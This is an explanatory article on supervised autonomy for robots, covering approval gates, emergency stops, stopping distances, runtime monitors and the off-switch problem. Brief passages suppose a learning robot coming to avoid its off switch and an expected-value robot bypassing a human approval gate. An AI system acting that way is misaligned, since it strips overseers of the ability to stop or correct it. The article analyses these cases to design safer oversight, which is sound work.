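# Human approval and interruption of autonomous robot plans: guarantees and supervision designs

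## How a human can approve or stop a robot's plan

Some robots decide what to do next by using software to turn data from cameras, laser scanners and other sensors into a *plan*. A plan is a sequence of actions or motions that the robot has not yet finished carrying out. The people who build or run these robots often want a human involved, and there are two basic ways to do this. The robot can wait at an *approval gate* until a person has accepted, chosen or corrected its plan. Or it can go ahead while a person stands ready to issue an *interruption*, a command that halts or suspends the plan. Both kinds of arrangement are called *supervised autonomy*. They exist in surgery, on roads, in space, on farms, in mines and in weapons, and they differ greatly in what they protect against.

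### From sensor data to a plan

A forklift fetching a pallet is a simple case. *A Voice-Commandable Robotic Forklift Working Alongside Humans in Minimally-Prepared Outdoor Environments* (Teller, Walter and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot built from a 2,700 kg Toyota lift truck for military outdoor warehouses. A supervisor on foot draws a rough circle around a pallet on a tablet that shows the view from the forklift's cameras. Software projects the circle outward from the camera as a cone and uses the laser returns inside it to locate the pallet and its slots. A planner finds a path clear of obstacles, and a controller slides the forks in, using new laser readings to correct their position as they move.

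The supervisor here acts at the start of the process, by choosing the goal. Unloading a truck takes four commands per pallet: come to the truck, take this pallet, go to the storage area, put it down there. Teller and colleagues wanted eventually to replace all of these with a single order to unload the truck. That would save the supervisor a lot of work, but the software would then choose the order of the pallets, the routes and where to put each pallet. Without an approval gate, nobody would see those choices before the forklift acted on them.

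An approval gate needs some output from the robot that a person can inspect. *ADAPT* (Huemer, Murschitz and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a construction-site forklift with separate software for detecting pallets, locating itself, sequencing the job and planning motions, and a person could in principle inspect the result of each stage. Newer robots may provide less to inspect if they use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and a worded instruction and outputs motor actions, often in a short burst called an action chunk (Luo, Bai and colleagues, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, 2026). *Integration of Vision-Language-Action Control for Autonomous Forklift Unloading with Limited Real-World Data* (2026) applies such a model to a 1/14-scale forklift. To reduce delay, the network computes while the forklift moves. A robot of this type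 may never have a complete route to the end of the job. A designer could still put a gate between subtasks, such as after the pickup and before the forklift backs out, but the person would be approving only a goal and leaving the motion to the network.

### Forms of approval

Suppose the forklift has planned how to clear a whole truck. The simplest approval gate shows a supervisor the entire plan and waits for a yes. The supervisor can then catch mistakes in how the steps fit together, such as a pallet set down where the next one has to pass. But the plan can become outdated before the forklift finishes it. For example, someone may park a van on the route after the supervisor approves the plan but before the forklift reaches the eighth pallet.

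The software can instead offer several plans and let the supervisor choose. The supervisor can then use knowledge that the sensors don't provide, such as that one lane floods after rain. But all the plans rely on the same interpretation of the scene, so if the software has misclassified a tarpaulin as solid ground, every plan may cross it. The supervisor therefore needs to be able to reject all of them.

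Asking for approval before each step keeps approvals up to date. *Traded Control with Autonomous Robots as Mixed Initiative Interaction* (Kortenkamp, Bonasso and colleagues, 1997) describes a simulated space-station robot with a semi-autonomous mode. Before every basic action, such as a grasp or an arm movement, the software asked the user whether the human or the robot should perform it. Answering these repeated queries is tedious, so the requirements the team drew from this early work included a way to release groups of tasks at once.

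Waiting for human approval takes even longer when the robot is far away. *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays* (Johnston and Rabe, 2006) describes supervising Robonaut, a NASA humanoid robot, over a link with a delay of 2 to 10 seconds. If each task takes time *T* and the delay is *D*, waiting for confirmation after every task lengthens the job by the ratio *D/T*. With five-second tasks and a ten-second delay, the waiting takes twice as long as the work. The system therefore lets the supervisor command several tasks ahead while software tracks which ones the robot has confirmed. The planner only advises the supervisor, who issues every command, and it revises its task list only when the supervisor requests a new one.

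A robot can also work alone until it meets a difficulty and then ask a person for help. Teller and colleagues' forklift signals that it is stuck whenever its planner cannot find a safe action toward the goal. The supervisor can then abandon the task, or anyone nearby can climb in and drive. Remote assistance for driverless cars is similar, with a distant person supplying information or advice but not steering or braking. This approach requires little human attention, but it works only when the software detects its own difficulty, so a forklift that has confidently identified the wrong pallet will not ask for help.

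The remaining form is a veto within a time limit. The tablet shows the plan and a countdown, and the forklift moves when the countdown ends unless the supervisor has objected.

### Consent and exception

In aviation, a machine under *management by consent* acts only if a person approves, while a machine under *management by exception* acts unless a person objects within a set time. The Airbus A320 airliner will not start a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enables it, which is management by consent. For much of the rest of a flight, an airliner's flight management computer follows the programmed route until the pilots change it. This is a looser form of management by exception, with no time limit for objecting.

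*Automation management strategies: pilot preferences and operational experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves. They most often cited control as the reason. Under high time pressure or a high workload, and for less critical tasks, their preference shifted toward management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot vetoes it. This shift is understandable but a little worrying, because busy pilots are also the least able to notice and veto a bad action in time. The survey measured only preferences, so it doesn't show which arrangement produces fewer errors.

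In practice, consent and exception differ when nobody answers, because the robot waits under consent and proceeds under exception. Under exception, an unanswered prompt can mean that the supervisor agreed, was looking elsewhere, or never received the message, and only the first is a judgement about the plan. A veto gate therefore needs a separate check that the person had a real chance to object. The forklift's tablet provides part of this check by exchanging a "heartbeat" signal with the truck ten times a second, and the truck pauses after several missed beats. This confirms that the tablet is connected, but not that anyone is looking at it.

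Requiring consent can fail because a person may approve a plan without checking it. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's proposal with too little scrutiny *automation bias*. Waiting for approval is also unsafe for some robots. A forklift in an empty lane can stand still until someone replies, whereas a drone left hovering will run out of battery. Designers therefore have to specify a *safe state* for each machine, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. For an aircraft in flight, stopping in place cannot be the safe state.

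### Ways of interrupting

People say "stop" to a robot and mean at least four different things.

| Interruption | What happens to the plan | Who controls the robot next | Example on Teller and colleagues' forklift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | It stays in memory | The planner, after a go-ahead | Someone shouts "Forklift stop moving" |
| Ordinary stop | The robot halts under control and drops it | The planner, with a new task | The supervisor abandons the task on the tablet |
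| Emergency stop | Hardware overrides it, whatever the planner is doing | Nobody, until a person restarts the machine | A radio switch cuts the ignition |
| Taking over | The person's own actions replace it | The person | A driver sits down in the cab or touches the brake, wheel or levers |

An emergency stop has to bypass the planner because the planner may be the faulty part. On the forklift, the kill switch acts through wiring at the lowest level of the system. A simple industrial controller just above that level keeps the brakes on unless it receives a regular signal from the software, so a crashed program also stops the forklift. The stop happens regardless of what the forklift was doing, and a sudden halt with a loaded pallet half off a truck bed creates a hazard of its own. Machinery standards therefore sort stops into categories by whether the power goes off at once or only after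 a controlled halt.

When a person takes over a robot and then hands back control, the software's record of the scene may be wrong. Kortenkamp and colleagues give the example of a user who means to grasp a lamp with the robot's left hand but mistakenly closes the right one on a fire extinguisher. Unless the software checks for the change, it may resume a plan made for an empty right hand. Their remedy was to have the robot look again at whatever the person's actions were likely to have changed. An approval given before the takeover should not be assumed to hold afterward either, because the scene may no longer be the one for which the person accepted the plan.

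Approval and interruption address different problems. Approval comes before the robot commits itself, so it can catch errors visible in the plan, such as a wrong pallet, a bad destination or a foolish route. Only approval helps with actions nobody can undo, such as a surgical cut, but it does nothing about a pedestrian who steps out a minute later. Interruption comes after commitment and can respond to the pedestrian, provided that a person notices, decides and acts in time. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the forklift would reach someone four metres ahead in two seconds, which must cover both the supervisor's reaction and the braking. Teller and colleagues therefore designed the truck to slow near obstacles and pause when anyone comes close, without waiting for the supervisor.

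### Where the idea came from

Engineers first wanted supervised robots to relieve the operator. Thomas Sheridan of MIT developed *supervisory control*, in which a person gives goals and instructions at intervals to a machine that senses and acts on its own between them. He and William Verplank applied it to underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how a human operator's control changes with the degree of automation. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and steering every joint of a distant arm was slow because the water was murky and signals were delayed. Letting a computer handle short parts of the work eased both problems.

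*Supervised Autonomy* (Cheng and Zelinsky, 2001) describes a framework of the same name with five components. The robot avoids collisions on its own. The user sees the same camera image that the robot's vision software uses, gives instructions in everyday terms, such as "go between" two door jambs, and receives an equally plain account of what happened. The user does all this through a simple touch screen with buttons to stop or abort. In the demonstration, a user guided a small robot from one office to another with seven instructions, in a building unfamiliar to both. When the robot lost sight of a landmark, it stopped and notified the user. This was a single mission with no comparison group, so it shows that the scheme can work but provides little evidence of how well.

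Their aim was to free the user from constant watching and commanding. An approval gate brings back some of that work, because it is useful only if the person approving plans pays attention. Much of the later disagreement over gate design comes from this conflict.

Sheridan and Verplank's report also introduced a famous ten-level scale, running from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human stops it in time. Those levels correspond to consent and exception, but the scale describes gates poorly, as do its successors, such as the levels of autonomy for surgical robots. A single machine can occupy several levels at once. For example, on the forklift a human picks the pallet, software picks the path, and the truck pauses for pedestrians automatically. The level can also change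 from one action to the next, as it did at every query in Kortenkamp and colleagues' system. The number also omits most of what matters at a gate. One level-five gate may draw the route over a live picture and give the human a minute to study it, while another may just flash "Proceed?" on a screen.

### What a gate promises

It is more useful to ask what a given gate guarantees, against which failures, and under what assumptions. A *safety guarantee* states that harm is excluded or bounded, given named assumptions. An *accountability guarantee* ensures that an identifiable person or organisation will answer for what the robot did. Every trajectory that the forklift's planner considers ends in a complete stop, and the software treats any object of suitable size as a possible person. This design could support a safety guarantee that the forklift will not drive into someone standing in its way,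 provided that the lasers detect the person in time and the brakes work. An accountability guarantee would need other things, such as a record of who accepted which plan, on what display and at what time, and a rule about who answers for it.

A record of who approved a plan and protection from harm can each exist without the other. A supervisor who taps yes three hundred times a shift leaves a complete record but may prevent nothing. A truck that always stops short of people protects them even if nobody can later find out who sent it down that lane. It is easy to present an approval step that only produces a signature as a safety measure.

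No single checkpoint covers every kind of failure, so each kind needs to be named. A person who reviews the forklift's route before approving it may catch a bad goal or a misread scene, but that approval doesn't protect against a brake fault or a van that arrives afterwards.

Assumptions about the human are the easiest to leave unstated: that the person is present, understands the display, has time to study it, and has the authority to reject the plan. Assumptions about the sensors apply to the approver as well as to the robot. Cheng and Zelinsky had good reason to give the user and the robot the same picture, because it makes the user's instructions sensible. But the shared picture is a weakness for someone checking a plan, because if the camera misses a hole in the ground, the supervisor misses it too. An independent view would be more useful for that check.

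The communication link can lose messages or delay them. Johnston and Rabe's software reports a missing confirmation from the robot but does not require a new plan by default, since the cause may be a communication gap rather than a failed task. Delay is a bigger problem for interruption than for approval. Over a link with a ten-second round trip, the supervisor sees an obstacle five seconds late, and the stop command takes another five seconds to arrive. A forklift at its full speed of 2 metres per second would travel 20 metres in those ten seconds, beyond the roughly 15-metre range of its own obstacle sensors. The supervisor's reaction time and the braking distance would add to those 20 metres.

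## What can be proved about stopping a robot

A stop command passes through several devices before the robot stands still, and a proof that the robot stops in time has to cover all of them. Engineers can put an upper limit on the delay in a relay or the distance a brake needs, but not on the time a person takes to notice that something is wrong. Most of the strong results about stopping therefore concern the machine. If they include a person, the person's only role in them is that he or she may trigger a stop the machine has already prepared.

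### From the button to standstill

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function that a single human action triggers to avert or reduce a hazard. The stop must work at all times and override every other operation, without disabling other protection such as the release of trapped people. The standard recommends a red button on a yellow background with no lettering. *ISO13850*, a guide from the switch manufacturer IDEC, explains that a person may hesitate over a label, especially one in a foreign language.

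Pressing the button typically opens contacts in a circuit that normally carries current, so a cut wire has the same effect as a press. A safety relay detects the loss of current and signals the motor drives to stop. This chain must meet at least performance level c or safety integrity level 1. Level c means an average of no more than about three dangerous failures per million hours. Even a hardwired stop can therefore fail, but engineers can calculate the probability from its few simple parts.

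The drives can then stop the robot in three ways, which the electrical standard IEC 60204-1 calls stop categories.

| Category | What the drives do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power immediately | The brakes act as fast as they can, and the robot may leave its planned path |
| 1 | Brake under power, then cut it | The robot normally stays on its path until it stands still |
| 2 | Brake under power and leave it on | The motors can hold the robot in position |

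Universal Robots' *Glossary* describes category 0 as an uncontrolled stop. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Subfunction* notes that after the power is cut, an arm's joints keep turning by inertia until the brakes grip. According to iTeh's *Safety of machinery*, a summary of the ISO standard, designers choose between categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop after a risk assessment. They may not use category 2 to shut down a machine when there is danger, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*.

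A category 1 stop relies on the drive to brake properly. ABB's *Product manual* for its IRC5 controller describes a stop in which the motors brake the arm and the controller cuts power after about one second. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* does not count the braking phase of a category 1 stop as safety-relevant, so the guarantee has to depend on the power cut that follows. If a drive failed to brake and a timer cut its power a second later, a machine moving at 2 metres per second would travel 2 metres before its brakes came on.

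After an emergency stop, the button stays latched until someone releases it by hand, and no start command works in the meantime. Releasing it only permits a restart, which needs a separate command. The machine's instructions must tell users to look for the cause before they release the button. IDEC also recommends switches that accept padlocks, so that each person working inside a robot's enclosure can lock the stop and keep the key.

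An enabling switch makes stopping the default. The robot moves only while a person holds the switch in its middle position, and it stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, either of which a startled person might do. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual for US workplace inspectors, describes this three-position design and a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second when a worker is teaching a robot by hand.

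Wireless controls need a similar default for a lost connection, such as the forklift's pause after several missed heartbeats. If the limit were five beats, the truck could run for half a second without a working link and travel 1 metre at full speed. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but stop the truck whenever the radio signal briefly faded. A wireless stop button looks the same whether or not it is connected, so ISO 13850 requires at least one permanently available stop on the machine. It also requires lights, covers or proper storage to keep people from reaching for a disconnected button.

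A spoken "stop" depends on much more software. *HATS* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one operator steers two robot arms while a language model plans the movements of two assistive arms. When the operator speaks, a speech recogniser transcribes the words and a parser picks out the arm and the action. Recognition alone takes 1.5 seconds. In collision tests, 90% of the spoken interventions worked, and a transcription error caused the only failure. That implies ten tests, far too few to estimate how often a spoken stop fails. Saying "stop" also starts a new movement that returns both assistive arms to their initial positions, which is convenient for collecting data but could injure someone whose hand is in the way. The system keeps a physical emergency stop as a final fallback.

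A sensor can also trigger a stop without any human command. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* describes dedicated safety inputs for connecting devices that detect people. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, now calls for a safety function to support the ordinary stop. ISO 13850 does not let designers use an emergency stop in place of guards or other safety functions.

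### How far the robot travels

Suppose a robot is moving at speed *v* when a hazard appears. A person needs a time *t*_human to notice it, decide and act, and the command then needs a time *t*_system to reach the brakes and engage them. The robot keeps moving at speed *v* during both periods and covers *v*(*t*_human + *t*_system). If it then brakes with a constant deceleration *a*, it stops in *v/a* seconds at an average speed of *v*/2, which adds *v*²/(2*a*). The total stopping distance is

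*d* = *v*(*t*_human + *t*_system) + *v*²/(2*a*).

Suppose a forklift is moving at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared and has a system delay of half a second. An automatic stop has no human delay, so it travels 1 metre before braking and 1 metre while braking. If a person needs 1.5 seconds to react, the total stopping distance rises from 2 metres to 5. The table uses the same braking and system delay for other ways of stopping.

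| How the stop starts | Speed | Time before braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor triggers it | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 2 m |
| A person presses a button | 2 m/s | 2 s | 5 m |
| A person speaks, and recognition takes 1.5 s | 2 m/s | 3.5 s | 8 m |
| A person presses a button over a link with a ten-second round trip | 2 m/s | 12 s | 25 m |
| A person releases an enabling switch at the manual speed limit | 0.25 m/s | 2 s | 0.52 m |

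At low speeds, most of the stopping distance comes from the delay. With a total delay of two seconds, braking adds more distance than the delay only above 8 metres per second. Better brakes would therefore do little to shorten the stopping distance of a forklift that relies on a person to stop it. To stop within the same 2 metres as the automatic system, the forklift would have to drive no faster than about 0.9 metres per second.

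The formula gives a guarantee only if every quantity in it has a known limit. Engineers can measure the worst braking on a wet floor with a full load and test the worst delay in a relay. But human reaction times vary with attention and workload, and a supervisor who is looking elsewhere may not react at all. With no upper limit on *t*_human, there is no upper limit on *d*. A proof that includes a human stop has to assume a maximum reaction time, and that assumption may be false on a given day. I would therefore trust the two-metre figure much more than the five-metre one.

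### Keeping a verified stop in reserve

The stopping distance also sets a safe speed. If crates hide everything more than 2 metres ahead, the forklift with automatic braking should not exceed 2 metres per second. Fail-safe motion planning extends this reasoning to curved paths and moving obstacles. Christian Pek, Matthias Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich developed it for automated cars in papers including *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (2020).

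The car's ordinary planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. Separate software calculates every position that other road users could reach in that time, given the traffic rules and physical limits on their movement. It then looks for a manoeuvre that branches off the proposed path, avoids all those positions and ends in a safe state. The car accepts the new plan only if the software finds such a manoeuvre and verifies it. Otherwise it uses the previous plan, which already has a verified manoeuvre.

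The proof is by induction, which means showing that the property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. *P*ₖ is the short stretch that the robot drives in planning cycle *k*, and *F*ₖ is the manoeuvre from the end of that stretch to a safe state.

1. The robot starts in a safe state, where it can remain.
2. Suppose that *P*ₖ and *F*ₖ are both verified. While the robot drives *P*ₖ, its planner proposes *P*ₖ₊₁ and *F*ₖ₊₁.
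3. If the software verifies both before *P*ₖ ends, the robot drives *P*ₖ₊₁ and keeps *F*ₖ₊₁ in reserve.
4. If the check fails or takes too long, the robot drives *F*ₖ, which starts from exactly the same place.

Either way, the robot's next movement is verified and the robot can still reach a safe state. The argument holds even if the planner is bad. If the planner proposed nonsense, the robot would stop constantly, but it would never carry out those proposals.

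For example, a forklift may be approaching a blind corner when its planner proposes continuing at full speed. A pedestrian could step out, so the plan fails the check and the truck begins its reserved braking manoeuvre. Once the sensors cover the area around the corner, a new plan may pass and the truck can speed up again.

The proof assumes that the sensors detect everything relevant and that other people stay within the predicted limits. It also assumes that the robot follows its path closely, brakes at least as hard as calculated, and ends in a state that remains safe for as long as it stays there. For cars, Pek and colleagues aim at *legal safety*, which means that the car does not cause a collision as long as others obey the traffic rules, although another driver can still run into it.

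A human interruption fits this scheme well. The command can trigger *F*ₖ, so the stop is verified even if the person had a poor reason for requesting it. A category 0 emergency stop, by contrast, may take the robot off the path that the proof covers, but designers still need one in case the verification software fails.

### A simple system that can overrule a complex one

Fail-safe planning has to verify new manoeuvres while the robot moves. The Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), moves more of that analysis to the design stage. A complex controller does the normal work, and a monitor switches to a simple, thoroughly analysed controller when necessary. Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose newer flight-control software is backed up by a controller based on the older 747's.

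Engineers first calculate a *recoverable region*, the set of conditions from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The monitor must switch to the simple controller while the machine is still inside that region, whatever the complex controller does before the next check. For the forklift, the simple controller could apply the brakes, and the region would contain every combination of speed and clear distance that leaves room to stop. At 2 metres per second, the forklift needs 2 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the forklift can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to act at 2.2 metres, assuming the forklift cannot speed up before the next check.

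As with fail-safe planning, the complex controller can be anything, including a neural network that nobody can verify. Robots that run on vision-language-action models are therefore good candidates for a *runtime monitor*, a separate and simpler system that checks the robot as it acts and can override its planner. But a monitor can use only what its sensors measure, and two recent systems show how much a proof or test can leave out.

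In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) added a monitor to a small wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The robot's navigation software sends speed commands through an intermediate program. If the laser scanner measures an obstacle within 5 centimetres, the monitor sends this program a stop request, and the program replaces every speed command with zero. The team used a model checker, which explores all possible behaviours of a program, to prove that whenever the monitor registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". They also proved that a simplified model of the intermediate program outputs zero speed whenever it has a stop request.

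"Eventually" has no time limit because the model checker could not express one, so a stop after an hour would satisfy the property. The monitor's program also records "stopped" itself after issuing the command, so the proof is about that internal record rather than the wheels' motion. Even with no delay, a robot braking at 2 metres per second squared can stop within 5 centimetres only if it is moving slower than about 0.45 metres per second.

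Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not cover perception errors, message delays or uncertainty in the motors, and that the prototype's monitor shares its laser scanner and computer with the software it supervises. A faulty scanner could therefore give both wrong data. In laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time the team moved a cone or barrel too close. In simulation, the monitor had to intervene often, even after the team adjusted the navigation software, which suggests that it was useful. The team also notes that a simple hardware cut-off could do the same job. They hope to verify more complicated responses, such as returning to a door.

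In *RoboAssist*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a humanoid that hands instruments to a surgeon in simulated operations. The robot has three layers of protection. It slows as it nears a protected area around the surgeon and stops at the boundary. During a handover, a vision-language model checks for risky movements and can make the robot back away. An independent supervisor monitors for abnormal forces, fast joint movement and persistent shaking, and its stop command overrides everything else.

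That last stop latches. The robot is stopped if there is an anomaly now, or if it was already stopped and nobody has sent a recovery signal. Under this rule, the software cannot release its own stop, and a recovery signal has no effect while an anomaly continues. Jia and colleagues offer no formal proof that the detectors catch every dangerous situation, so the rule guarantees only what happens after a detection.

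The force response took about 20 milliseconds, while the vision-language model took 4.8 seconds, long enough for a hand moving at 0.25 metres per second to travel about 1.2 metres. The two response times are not directly comparable, because they are measured from different triggers, and a force sensor may react only after the robot has touched someone. In tests where the cameras could not see the hazard, the supervisor raised the rate of protective responses from 40% to 100%. There were only five such trials, so this evidence is encouraging but weak.

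### When standing still is dangerous

All of these methods need a safe state, and for some machines standing still is not safe. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its software keeps correcting its balance. China's first national standards for humanoids, which take effect in April 2027, require the robot to update its information about its own body at least 200 times a second, according to the Beijing Daily article *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026). A category 0 stop cuts the power, which ends that balancing. As a rough guide, the top of a rigid 1.7-metre pole toppling over hits the floor at about 7 metres per second.

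This conflicts with two principles of ISO 13850. An emergency stop must not create additional hazards, and people should be able to press the button without considering the consequences. Someone who sees a humanoid squeezing a colleague's arm would have to consider whether pressing the button will make the robot fall on the colleague. OSHA notes that a hydraulic arm can also drop on a worker when it loses pressure. But a fixed arm can have brakes that hold it up without power, while brakes in a humanoid's joints would not stop the whole body from tipping over.

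A report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume the machine is fixed or statically stable. According to BSI's *Robotics*, a proposal for a new standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not address the risks of mobility, and the one for service robots does not cover factories. ISO's *Robotics* describes the resulting draft, ISO 25785-1, which had reached the committee stage by mid-2026. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or hospital.

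A humanoid could instead lower itself before switching off. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a robot from Agility Robotics that drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner. Kneeling shortens any fall and can give the robot a more stable base. But it requires power and working balance software, and a hardwired emergency stop is meant to work even when the software has failed. A designer can have the robot kneel first and cut the power after a fixed time, as in a category 1 stop, but the robot can still fall if the kneeling fails.

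Slowing down also helps. The Chinese standards recommend at most 0.5 metres per second near people. With the same delays and braking as before, a robot moving at that speed would stop automatically in about 0.3 metres, although a walking robot may also have to finish its step.

Stopping can be dangerous for other machines too. A surgical tool that freezes inside a patient can tear tissue that moves with each breath, and one that goes limp may release a blood vessel it was clamping. An aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. A car that stops in a motorway lane relies on the drivers behind it to avoid it. At 30 metres per second, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 120 metres to stop. Moving out of the lane is not always safer. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

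The right response can also change during a task. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) recommends that engineers define approved ways to exit each action, then withdraw the robot's authorization at random points and compare its behaviour with the approved exit. Testing at random points is sensible because an arm that can safely freeze above an empty table may not be able to while pouring molten metal. Random testing can still miss a dangerous moment that lasts a fraction of a second.

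### Robots that learn from being stopped

Another difficulty is that interruptions can affect what a robot learns from experience. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) for reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward.

One example is a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and carries it back in. The person only wants to protect the robot, but the robot may learn that going outside earns less reward and stop doing it. In other settings, the same kind of learning could lead a robot to avoid places where people can reach its off switch.

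Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether a system meets this definition depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Suppose fetching a box from outside earns 10 points and sorting earns 6, but a person interrupts half of the trips outside, and the interrupted trips earn nothing.

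- **Sarsa**, a standard learning algorithm, updates its estimate using the action that actually comes next, including one that a person forces on it. It values going outside at about 5 points, so it learns to stay inside.
- **Q-learning**, another standard algorithm, uses the best action available next, even if a person prevented the robot from taking it. It values going outside at about 10 points and keeps going out.

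Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible under the conditions of the proof. Sarsa is not, but a small change makes it so, which is to update using an action the robot would have chosen itself instead of the forced one. Orseau and Armstrong also showed that an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer to run, can be made safely interruptible with suitable exploration.

The result for Q-learning assumes that the robot faces a finite number of situations, can keep revisiting all of them, and never stops trying every action. The chance of interruption can approach certainty only gradually, because a robot interrupted every time from the start would never discover what its own action leads to. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how the robot behaves while it is still learning. Robots that learn with large neural networks generally don't meet these conditions,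 because they have to generalise to situations they have never visited.

Safe interruptibility also does not guarantee that the stop works. A robot with no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown could still have faulty brakes. And many robots do not learn while they operate, so a stop does not affect their later behaviour unless engineers add the recording to the training data for the next version.

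Engineers sometimes train robots on interruptions, because an interruption can contain useful information. Lin and colleagues mention several systems that learn from human interventions. If a supervisor stops a robotic forklift because it was about to crush a pallet, the robot should learn to avoid that action, but not if the supervisor stops it because of rain or a lunch break. The command looks the same in both cases, so the training data needs a record of why the person stopped the robot.

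## What can be proved about approving a plan

If an approval gate always waits for an answer, engineers can prove that the robot starts nothing without approval. The proof doesn't establish how much harm the gate prevents, which depends on how often the robot's plans are bad, how well the person tells bad plans from good ones, and how long that judgment stays correct. Nobody can determine these quantities in advance, but simple arithmetic relating them shows that some approval steps can't prevent as much harm as people hope.

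### Approval as a filter

Suppose a robot proposes 1,000 plans, of which 5% would cause harm. The supervisor catches 80% of the harmful plans and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones.

| | Harmful plans | Good plans |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 |
| Rejected | 40 | 95 |
| Approved | 10 | 855 |

Of the 865 approved plans, 10 are harmful, or about 1.2%. Requiring approval has cut the risk per executed plan to roughly a quarter of what it was. The supervisor also rejected 95 good plans, so most of the rejections were mistakes.

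More generally, let *h* be the harmful share of proposals, *c* the share of harmful plans that the person catches and *r* the share of good plans that the person wrongly rejects. The harmful share of approved plans is then

*h*(1 − *c*) / [*h*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)].

If *c* equals *r*, this equals *h*. For example, a supervisor who rejects one plan in ten at random slows the robot down without changing its risk. A large number of rejections is therefore weak evidence that a gate works.

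The trade-off is worse for a robot that produces fewer harmful plans. Suppose only 0.1% of plans are harmful and the supervisor, who hardly ever sees one, catches half. Out of 100,000 plans, the supervisor stops 50 harmful ones and rejects 9,990 good ones, or about 200 good plans for each harmful one stopped. The gate is worthwhile only if a harmful plan does at least 200 times as much damage as a wrong rejection. That is easily true for a forklift that might crush someone, since a wrong rejection means perhaps a minute of replanning, but probably not for a robot that might put a cup in the wrong bin.

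So far we have assumed that the supervisor sees the scene accurately. Now suppose that 20 of the 50 harmful plans in the first example arise because the software misread the scene, for example by labelling a hole as solid ground, and that the supervisor sees only the robot's own picture. Those 20 plans look exactly like good ones, so the supervisor rejects 10% of them, the same rate as for good plans. The supervisor therefore catches 2 of these 20 plans and 24 of the other 30. That leaves 24 harmful plans among the 879 approved, or 2.7% instead of 1.2%.

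A second supervisor helps little if both supervisors look at the same mistaken picture. The harmful share falls only to 2.2%, because nearly all the remaining harmful plans are ones that neither person can recognise. Giving a single supervisor a true view would reduce it more, back to 1.2%. With two supervisors who both have a true view and make independent mistakes, it falls to about 0.3%.

### When waiting for a person is worth it

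The filter calculation assumes that the robot always goes through the gate. But a robot that chooses the action with the highest expected value may have a reason to bypass it, and *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when it does. In the paper's model, the robot can act at once, shut itself off, or show its plan to a person, who either allows it or switches the robot off. The plan is worth *U* to the person, and shutting down is worth 0. The robot aims to maximise the person's benefit, but it has only a probability distribution for *U*.

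If the person knows *U* and answers correctly, the plan goes ahead only when *U* is positive. Waiting is then worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E means the average over the robot's uncertainty. A robot that decides alone has to rely on its average estimate, so the best it can get is max(E[*U*], 0). The gain from deferring is

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0).

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone yields 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfect approver blocks the plan only when it is bad, so deferring yields 6 on average.

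Real approvers make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *ε*, good plans contribute 6(1 − *ε*) and bad ones subtract 4*ε*, for a total of 6 − 10*ε*. Deferring beats acting alone only if *ε* is below 0.4. That threshold is easy to meet, but it changes with the robot's confidence and the stakes.

| What the robot believes about *U* | Acting alone | Perfect approver | Approver who errs at rate *ε* | Deferring pays if |
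|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 (60%) or −10 (40%) | 2 | 6 | 6 − 10*ε* | *ε* < 0.40 |
| +10 (95%) or −10 (5%) | 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 − 10*ε* | *ε* < 0.05 |
| +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 − 14.5*ε* | *ε* < 0.34 |

If a bad plan loses as much as a good one gains, asking a person for approval helps only when the person is wrong less often than the robot. Even a fairly careless person is worth asking if a bad plan loses ten times as much. Compared with no gate, the supervisor from the filter example, who catches 80% of harmful plans and rejects 10% of good ones, lowers the average to 8.45 in the second row but raises it from 4.5 to 7.55 in the third.

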